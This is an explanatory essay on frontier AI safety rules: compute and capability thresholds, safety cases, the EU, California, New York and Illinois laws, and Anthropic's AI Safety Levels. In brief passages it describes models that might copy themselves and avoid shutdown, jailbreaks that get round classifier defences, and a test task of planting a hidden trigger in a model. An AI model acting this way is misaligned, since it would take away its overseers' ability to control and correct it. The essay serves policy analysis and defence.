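# Graduated capability tiers and single thresholds in frontier AI safety rules

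## What thresholds, tiers and safety cases are

Frontier AI safety rules set out what developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must do to prevent severe harm, such as a user getting effective help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies began writing such rules for themselves in 2023, and the European Union, California and New York have since passed laws of their own. Almost every rule needs a trigger, a condition that a model or developer must meet before duties apply, because precautions that suit a model with weapons expertise would be excessive for an ordinary chatbot.

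Some rules use capability tiers, which are bands of model capability that each carry their own duties, and the developer's duties increase as the model becomes more capable. Others, mostly laws, use a single threshold. All of the rule's duties apply at once when a model or developer crosses the threshold, and none apply before then.

### The if-then commitment

The companies' capability tiers are based on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release, or even further development, until they are. In the primer's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y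 requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. Neither safeguard is much use alone, since anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, proposed that developers keep their protective measures ahead of their systems' dangerous capabilities. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research group that tests models for such capabilities. Under this proposal, a good policy names the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, and the tests that would give early warning. It also commits the developer to pause if protections fall behind, and lets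 outsiders check that the developer is complying.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first such policy in the same month. It modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, in which a higher level means stricter containment. The comparison is limited because a laboratory usually knows which organism it is about to handle, whereas a developer has to test a new model to learn what it can do. Anthropic made the same point by imagining a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework within a few months, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

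Part of the attraction was political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment. Its most demanding requirements apply only if the capability appears. METR added the condition that the evaluations be accurate enough, and the argument depends heavily on that condition.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Ideally, testers would give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another, and compare how many in each group could build a weapon. The difference would be the uplift, or how much better people do with the model than without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use harmless stand-ins or question sets. The question sets, which were far more common when the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the field in 2024, are strictly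 easier than the real task. Failing them can therefore help rule out danger, because a model that fails an easy test probably cannot do the real task, but passing them shows little. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin, acting when tests suggest that the capability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly present. When it announced its restructured policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high.

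### What a threshold measures

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds set on computing power, on model capability and on risk itself.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts. But it is also the least direct indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

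A capability threshold describes something a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's policy of that year: the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is closer to what people fear, but it still leaves out how many people want such help and how well society could withstand an attack.

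A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk is in principle the right quantity to limit, but estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting it indirectly, by choosing a tolerable level of risk, modelling the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold where estimated risk would exceed that level.

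Suppose, for example, that society will tolerate one successful attack in a thousand years, and that ten groups each attempt one every year. Each attempt can then have at most about a one in ten thousand chance of success, and the threshold should be set at the level of model help that would raise the chance above that. If a hundred groups are trying, the tolerable chance falls to one in a hundred thousand and the threshold should come down, even though no model has changed. Every capability threshold depends on assumptions like these about the world, whether or not its drafters wrote them down.

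A single law can combine a compute threshold with capability tiers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes a regime that first uses training compute to identify models of concern, then uses capability thresholds to sort them into lower and higher systemic risk, with stricter duties for the higher-risk group.

### One large step or several small ones

It helps to picture each design as a function from capability to duty. Let c be a model's capability and D(c) the burden of duties on its developer. With a single threshold at T and a duty bundle B,

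D(c) = 0 if c < T, and D(c) = B if c ≥ T.

The graph is flat, jumps once, and is flat again. A ladder has thresholds T₁ < T₂ < … < Tₙ, and each adds some duties b₁, b₂, … bₙ. For a model that has reached the first k of them,

D(c) = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ.

If the additions sum to B, a model at the top of the ladder is subject to the same duties as under the single threshold, but the duties rise in smaller steps. A cliff effect, a large change in duties from a small change in what the tester measures, can still occur at any step, though with n equal steps each jump is only B/n. Drafters must also locate n boundaries instead of one, and somebody needs a test good enough to tell the two sides of each boundary apart. Where no such test exists, the ladder has false precision, meaning that its classes look more exact than the evidence behind them.

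This picture is much simplified. Duties are not really one number, and a developer with separate tiers for biology and cyberattack has two staircases. In many laws the horizontal axis is training compute, and capability is only presumed to rise with it. No one observes c directly. Developers see test results, and a developer who wants a safety margin of size m will act at T − m.

### Safety cases

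A threshold determines when a developer has obligations. The main tool for judging whether the developer has done enough to meet them is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They spread to other sectors as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of assuring safety by following set design rules.

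*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for a current model. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks a set of dangerous capabilities. The evidence is evaluation reports and the findings of outside testers. The scope is public access through an online account, until the model has improved by more than a set amount and the developer must make a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

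A safety case has to reach a conclusion about the outcome, whereas a completed checklist shows that a developer took certain steps, such as running the best available tests. The safety case also starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe until someone gives a convincing argument to the contrary. In practice, a safety case can easily become a checklist. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument between the two. A test score used this way shows little more than that the developer ran the test, because nothing explains why a model with that score could not be used for such an attack, given the people who will use it and the tools they will have.

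Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do, and that critics say they give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They mainly object that developers write AI safety cases at the end of development. Aircraft safety comes from careful choices throughout design rather than from successful test flights. If that criticism is right, a rule that requires a safety case only when a model is ready for release applies rather late.

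The simplest safety case for a model is that it is unable to do the harm, and that case fails once the model crosses a well-placed capability threshold. The developer then has to argue either that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use the capability harmfully. Both are much harder to show, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of such models.

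### What a rule settles in advance

Under any design, someone must decide which models or developers the rule covers, and someone must decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, is acceptable. Thresholds suit the first decision, and arguments suit the second.

The division is not strict, however, because drafters can answer part of the second question in advance when they write a tier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in pairs. When an indicator of risk reaches one level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach another. Checking a particular model against such a pair can be almost mechanical, but the drafters still have to justify, when they write the policy, why meeting the second level keeps residual risk tolerable.

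One reason to set limits in advance is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. Buhl and colleagues, however, doubt that anyone can write specific commitments today for future systems that nobody understands well. Tiered frameworks differ mainly in how they respond to this tension, as shown by what each tier specifies in advance.

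A tier may specify which safeguards a developer must have in place. This stated set of protections, such as misuse filters or security for the model's weights, is called a safeguard standard. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), each safety level was a set of technical and operational measures, and when a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to move up to the next set.

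A tier may instead set when the developer must have safeguards in place. In OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model at the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release, and security controls during development. At the Critical level, the developer must also sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The duty is worded much the same at both levels and differs mainly in when it applies.

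A tier may instead set how strong the safety argument must be. Such an assurance standard might accept ordinary test results at a low tier and require a full safety case with independent review at a higher one, while leaving the choice of safeguards open. Google DeepMind's first framework left that choice open. The Carnegie Endowment noted that it listed possible mitigations without assigning them to capability levels, so the company would decide case by case. Under a rule like that, outsiders have little to rely on except the quality of the argument.

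### How many companies have a framework

In its December 2025 survey, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy of this kind: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Sixteen companies had promised one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had still not published a policy, including Mistral and Zhipu.

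All twelve policies include safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, promise safeguards without specifying what level of capability would require stronger ones. Nine policies state conditions for halting deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

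These figures show whether frameworks include an element, not how strong that element is. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, even though capability thresholds should be based on that tolerance.

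METR's count is still the most recent full one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June of that year, covers nine developers and leaves out several of METR's twelve. It found new or updated frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none at Z.ai (the renamed Zhipu), Alibaba or DeepSeek. Its reviewers urged Mistral to publish a framework. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, so METR's tally of halting conditions probably overstates what their policies now commit them to.

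## Laws with one threshold and the duties it sets off

The company frameworks are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own promises. The European Union passed binding rules in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have followed. California's legislators cited the uneven voluntary frameworks as one reason for acting. In the opening findings of SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), they note that the major developers publish frameworks but that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. All four laws start from the number of operations used to train a model and attach a set of duties to that number.

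### The EU AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model formally belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That definition is hard to apply with confidence, so the article presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model above that threshold then has the burden of arguing that it does not belong in the class.

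Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission may also designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have wide reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. Six months after a designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission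 may also change the 10^25 figure without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve.

The duty bundle is in Article 55. A developer of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
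- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Most developers show compliance by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. The code sets deadlines for the four broad duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must finalise a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch. It must submit a report on the model before release, and it has as little as two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure. The code also requires developers to write their own risk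 tiers.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for developers with a turnover above €500 million, and one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding documents or access to a model. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice.

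The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a higher compute threshold with a minimum training cost. According to a 2024 California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, calculated at market rates for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, the state administration could have changed the compute threshold every year. In the version published by the California Legislature, the Government Operations Agency would have done this by issuing regulations for a board to approve.

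The bill would have imposed much heavier duties on developers above its threshold than any state law passed since. A developer would have needed a detailed safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to both the threshold and the duties. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

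A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 compute threshold. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that it became law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. SB 53 drops the $100 million price test and instead distinguishes two kinds of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company cannot avoid being classed as large by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

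Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, giving facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer also may not retaliate against safety staff who report such dangers.

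A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its release reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

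None of this requires a developer to reach a particular level of safety. A second California State Assembly analysis, written while SB 53 was before the Assembly, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and leaves developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. But a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

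SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's notification, rebuttal and designation procedures. A developer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and if the Attorney General disagrees, the dispute goes to court. No official can change the threshold. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can make them. An earlier draft would have given that power to the Attorney General, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

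### New York's RAISE Act

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she attached a memorandum complaining that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with legislators to amend it, mainly by aligning it with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. In the negotiations, New York gave up a third-party audit, whistleblower protections and higher fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

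The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The framework duty is slightly stricter, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" the topic. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has.

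The larger difference is that New York is creating a regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, write rules to implement the law and consider adding reporting requirements if it thinks they would help. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and a developer does not have to show in it that a model is safe, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. For the more serious violations, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

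The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois revived the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The state is the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. The law's trigger and revenue threshold are again the same.

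The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that left the state Senate, requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. It gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on site and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the strength of the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

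The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's transparency and framework section, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's disclosure statement and whistleblower protections apply from 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028. Fines match New York's, and skipping the audit is a violation. The same briefing argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide.

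| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who judges | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Training above 10^25 operations, which the developer can rebut, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risk, report incidents, secure the model | The Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
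| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Release reports and incident reports; large developers add a framework and risk summaries | The developer first, then a court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | As in California, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement for large developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
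| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with main duties from 2028) | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | The auditor on compliance; a court if the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### Federal bills and the state laws

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, an account of a debate held on 1 December, that states were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The closest candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill uses the same compute threshold and includes compute used for later substantial modifications.

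The bill would add a third class of developer above California's two. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, licensed verification organisations would continually assess "very large" developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law contains a similar suspension power.

The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which cover most of the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws survive. As of early December, she was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and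 colleagues, 2026). As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws by other means, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court. As Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, none of these measures is a statute. A federal law could override SB 53, but no such law exists yet.

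### Steps inside the single threshold

These laws are less binary than the flat line and single jump that represent a single threshold. In the three states, duties depend on training compute c and on revenue r:

D(c, r) = 0 if c ≤ 10^26,

D(c, r) = B₁ if c > 10^26 and r ≤ $500 million,

D(c, r) = B₁ + B₂ if c > 10^26 and r > $500 million.

B₁ is the short release report and the other basic duties, and B₂ adds the framework, the risk summaries and, in Illinois, the audit. The main penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers, so in practice companies below the revenue line lack a strong legal reason to comply even with the basic duties. A smaller company that ignored the incident-reporting rule would break California's law without risking the $1 million penalty, although whistleblowers could still sue it.

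The EU also has a lower tier of duties that applies to all developers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, give technical information to the businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations, one-hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk.

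Because the American threshold is ten times the European one, the two can class the same model differently. Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up with no revenue trains one with 2 × 10^26. In the EU, both face the full systemic-risk duties unless they persuade the Commission otherwise. In California, the large company has no duties for its model, and the start-up has only the basic ones.

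None of these steps measures what a model can do. A developer moves from California's lower class to its higher one by earning more money, even if its model has not changed. So although the laws have several classes, they are still single-threshold designs with respect to capability. Where they mention capability tiers, they leave developers to define them.

### Why legislators chose compute and revenue

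When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training or release if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Compute meets these criteria better than any available capability test.

A company can estimate before training starts when it will reach a compute threshold. Suppose it runs 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations after about 145 days. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips are in the data centre can make the same estimate. A capability test, by contrast, can't be run until there is a model to test, and its result can depend on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

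A compute threshold also limits who has to comply. In a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, supporters argued that the 10^26 threshold covers only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The revenue threshold exempts new companies that might struggle with the paperwork, and accountants have usually checked the revenue figure already. Legislators elsewhere have found the two thresholds easy to copy. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill with the same thresholds, which failed in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it.

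Both numbers are open to dispute. The state laws count the compute used for any "material" modification towards the total, and developers may disagree about what is material. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, it has arguably built a new model, so the compute used to train the large model would not count towards the small model's total. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

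### What compute misses

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to all four laws. A model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained mainly to write marketing copy. Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger than compute, since a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but no revenue could train a highly dangerous model and remain in the lower class.

Two technical changes have made training compute a less informative measure of capability. One is inference-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Models can often solve harder problems with more computation at this stage, but none of it counts toward the training total. The state laws partly address this by counting the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. But two models with identical training totals can still perform very differently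 if one uses a hundred times more computation on each question.

The other is more efficient training. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that once took 10^26 operations then takes about 10^25 a little over two years later, and soon after that a developer could reproduce it without crossing even the EU's line. The most capable models are still likely to stay above the line, because leading developers also use the better methods and generally use the saved compute to train more capable models. The models that fall below it are those of developers two or three years behind. If the leading models of two or three years earlier were already dangerous, a fixed compute line will miss models that can cause serious harm.

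Defenders reply that the trigger only selects which developers to examine, like the first filter that Koessler and colleagues recommend. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models. In California, a developer wrongly caught by the filter has to write some documents but can still release its model. In the EU, it can try to rebut the presumption. SB 1047 was harder to defend this way because the same kind of filter led to much heavier duties.

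The reply does less to answer the worry about dangerous models below the line, because the filter never catches them. The EU's design is stronger here, because the Commission can designate a model on the basis of its capabilities or its reach, however little compute went into it. But the Commission must first learn about the model, and the developer of a model below the line has no duty to notify it. The American states have no power to designate models. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

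## Fixed safeguards for each tier in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

These laws leave developers to write their own capability tiers, and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the oldest. From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic attached a fixed set of protections to each level. It then kept the protections it had already built but stopped specifying protections for later levels.

### The first version and its numerical triggers

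In Anthropic's 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the Claude models of the time, which sometimes gave weapons information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level kept the safeguards of the level below and added more.

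The measures came in two parts. Containment measures, called security in later versions, dealt with the risks of having the model at all, mainly theft of its weights. Anthropic had to have them in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. Deployment measures dealt with misuse by people using the model, including Anthropic's own staff. A company with good security but weak misuse filters could therefore keep training a model but not release it.

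A model reached the threshold for self-copying if it passed half the tasks that testers set it. Each task would take an expert two to eight hours. One example was retraining an open-source language model so that it insults anyone who asks for its birthday and otherwise behaves normally. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts.

Anthropic also set a numerical safety margin, based on effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better training methods. It aimed to make its tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and it would repeat them after every fourfold increase. If the danger began at effective compute E, a model just below E/6 would not trigger the tests, and the next round would come at just under 4E/6, still about a third short of the danger. If a model triggered the tests before the next level's containment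 measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume without those measures only if closer analysis showed that the tests had been too cautious, and it then had to write new tests.

Anthropic dropped much of this precision after a year. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict a margin with confidence. It had also run one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard methods for getting the best performance from a model. Version 2.0 of the policy removed the pass mark and the sixfold margin but still called for full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Anthropic now had to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it.

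The new default was more cautious but harder for outsiders to check. One reader commented on Anthropic's announcement of the change that "some opaque internal process" now decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The reader also claimed that the old policy had required Anthropic to design its tests in advance, but withdrew that claim after another reader corrected it. The rest of the complaint is fair, because the first policy at least stated a pass mark, while the second left the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who reviewed a report by Anthropic's own staff.

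By May 2025 the policy had four capability thresholds in two domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and research and development on AI itself (AI R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic had to have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
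| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 deployment and security standards (expected, but undefined) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case" |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least the ASL-4 security standard (undefined), and probably an affirmative case |

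### What ASL-3 requires

The first policy listed many specific measures for ASL-3. From version 2.0 on, Anthropic mostly stated the result the measures had to achieve, so a good deal of the standard depended on argument even while the tiers were in force. To meet the deployment standard, the company must map the ways someone could misuse the model catastrophically, build several layers of defence, and find and repair failures quickly. Expert testers with realistic resources must be highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. The standard sets no number of testing hours and no pass mark, because Anthropic thought a sensible mark would depend on how well it monitored the model and how fast it could respond.

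The plans Anthropic published in 2024 describe the layers in practice. Access controls match the safeguards to the user, so Anthropic can relax some filters for a vetted laboratory with a legitimate need. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, scan requests and answers in real time and update their score as the main model writes its answer. In the slower monitoring that follows, a cheap model might pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. In the last layer, Anthropic looks for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, and patches them. Anthropic put the ASL-3 standard into force in May 2025. In its 2026 announcement, it said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise would have.

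The security standard protects the model's weights. Anthropic's plans included requiring more than one person to authorise access, granting access only for a limited time, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. The company expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state hackers who run broad, untargeted campaigns. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. This exclusion follows from the threshold, because a model that helps a science graduate build a known weapon adds little to what a state can already do. Anthropic had to confirm this by further testing before it could rely on ASL-3.

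The standard also excludes insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-3 security therefore still covers employees who cannot reach those systems. Anthropic widened the exclusion this far in version 2.2, in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into force. It reasoned that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that only a few employees would be able to steal the weights. The argument has a gap, because a single insider could publish the weights and give an unguarded model to anyone with the hardware to run it.

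### The levels above ASL-3

The highest biosafety level covers the most dangerous known pathogens, but Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its own higher levels described systems nobody had built. It compared the exercise to building an aeroplane while flying it, and made what it called an iterative commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, ASL-5 by the time it reached ASL-4, and so on.

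The policy's description of ASL-4 was only a guess. The level might cover models that had become the main source of national security risk in some field, or that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them. Security would have to make stealing the model prohibitively expensive for a state, even one helped by a significant number of employees and by the model itself. Outside auditors would check the company's measures.

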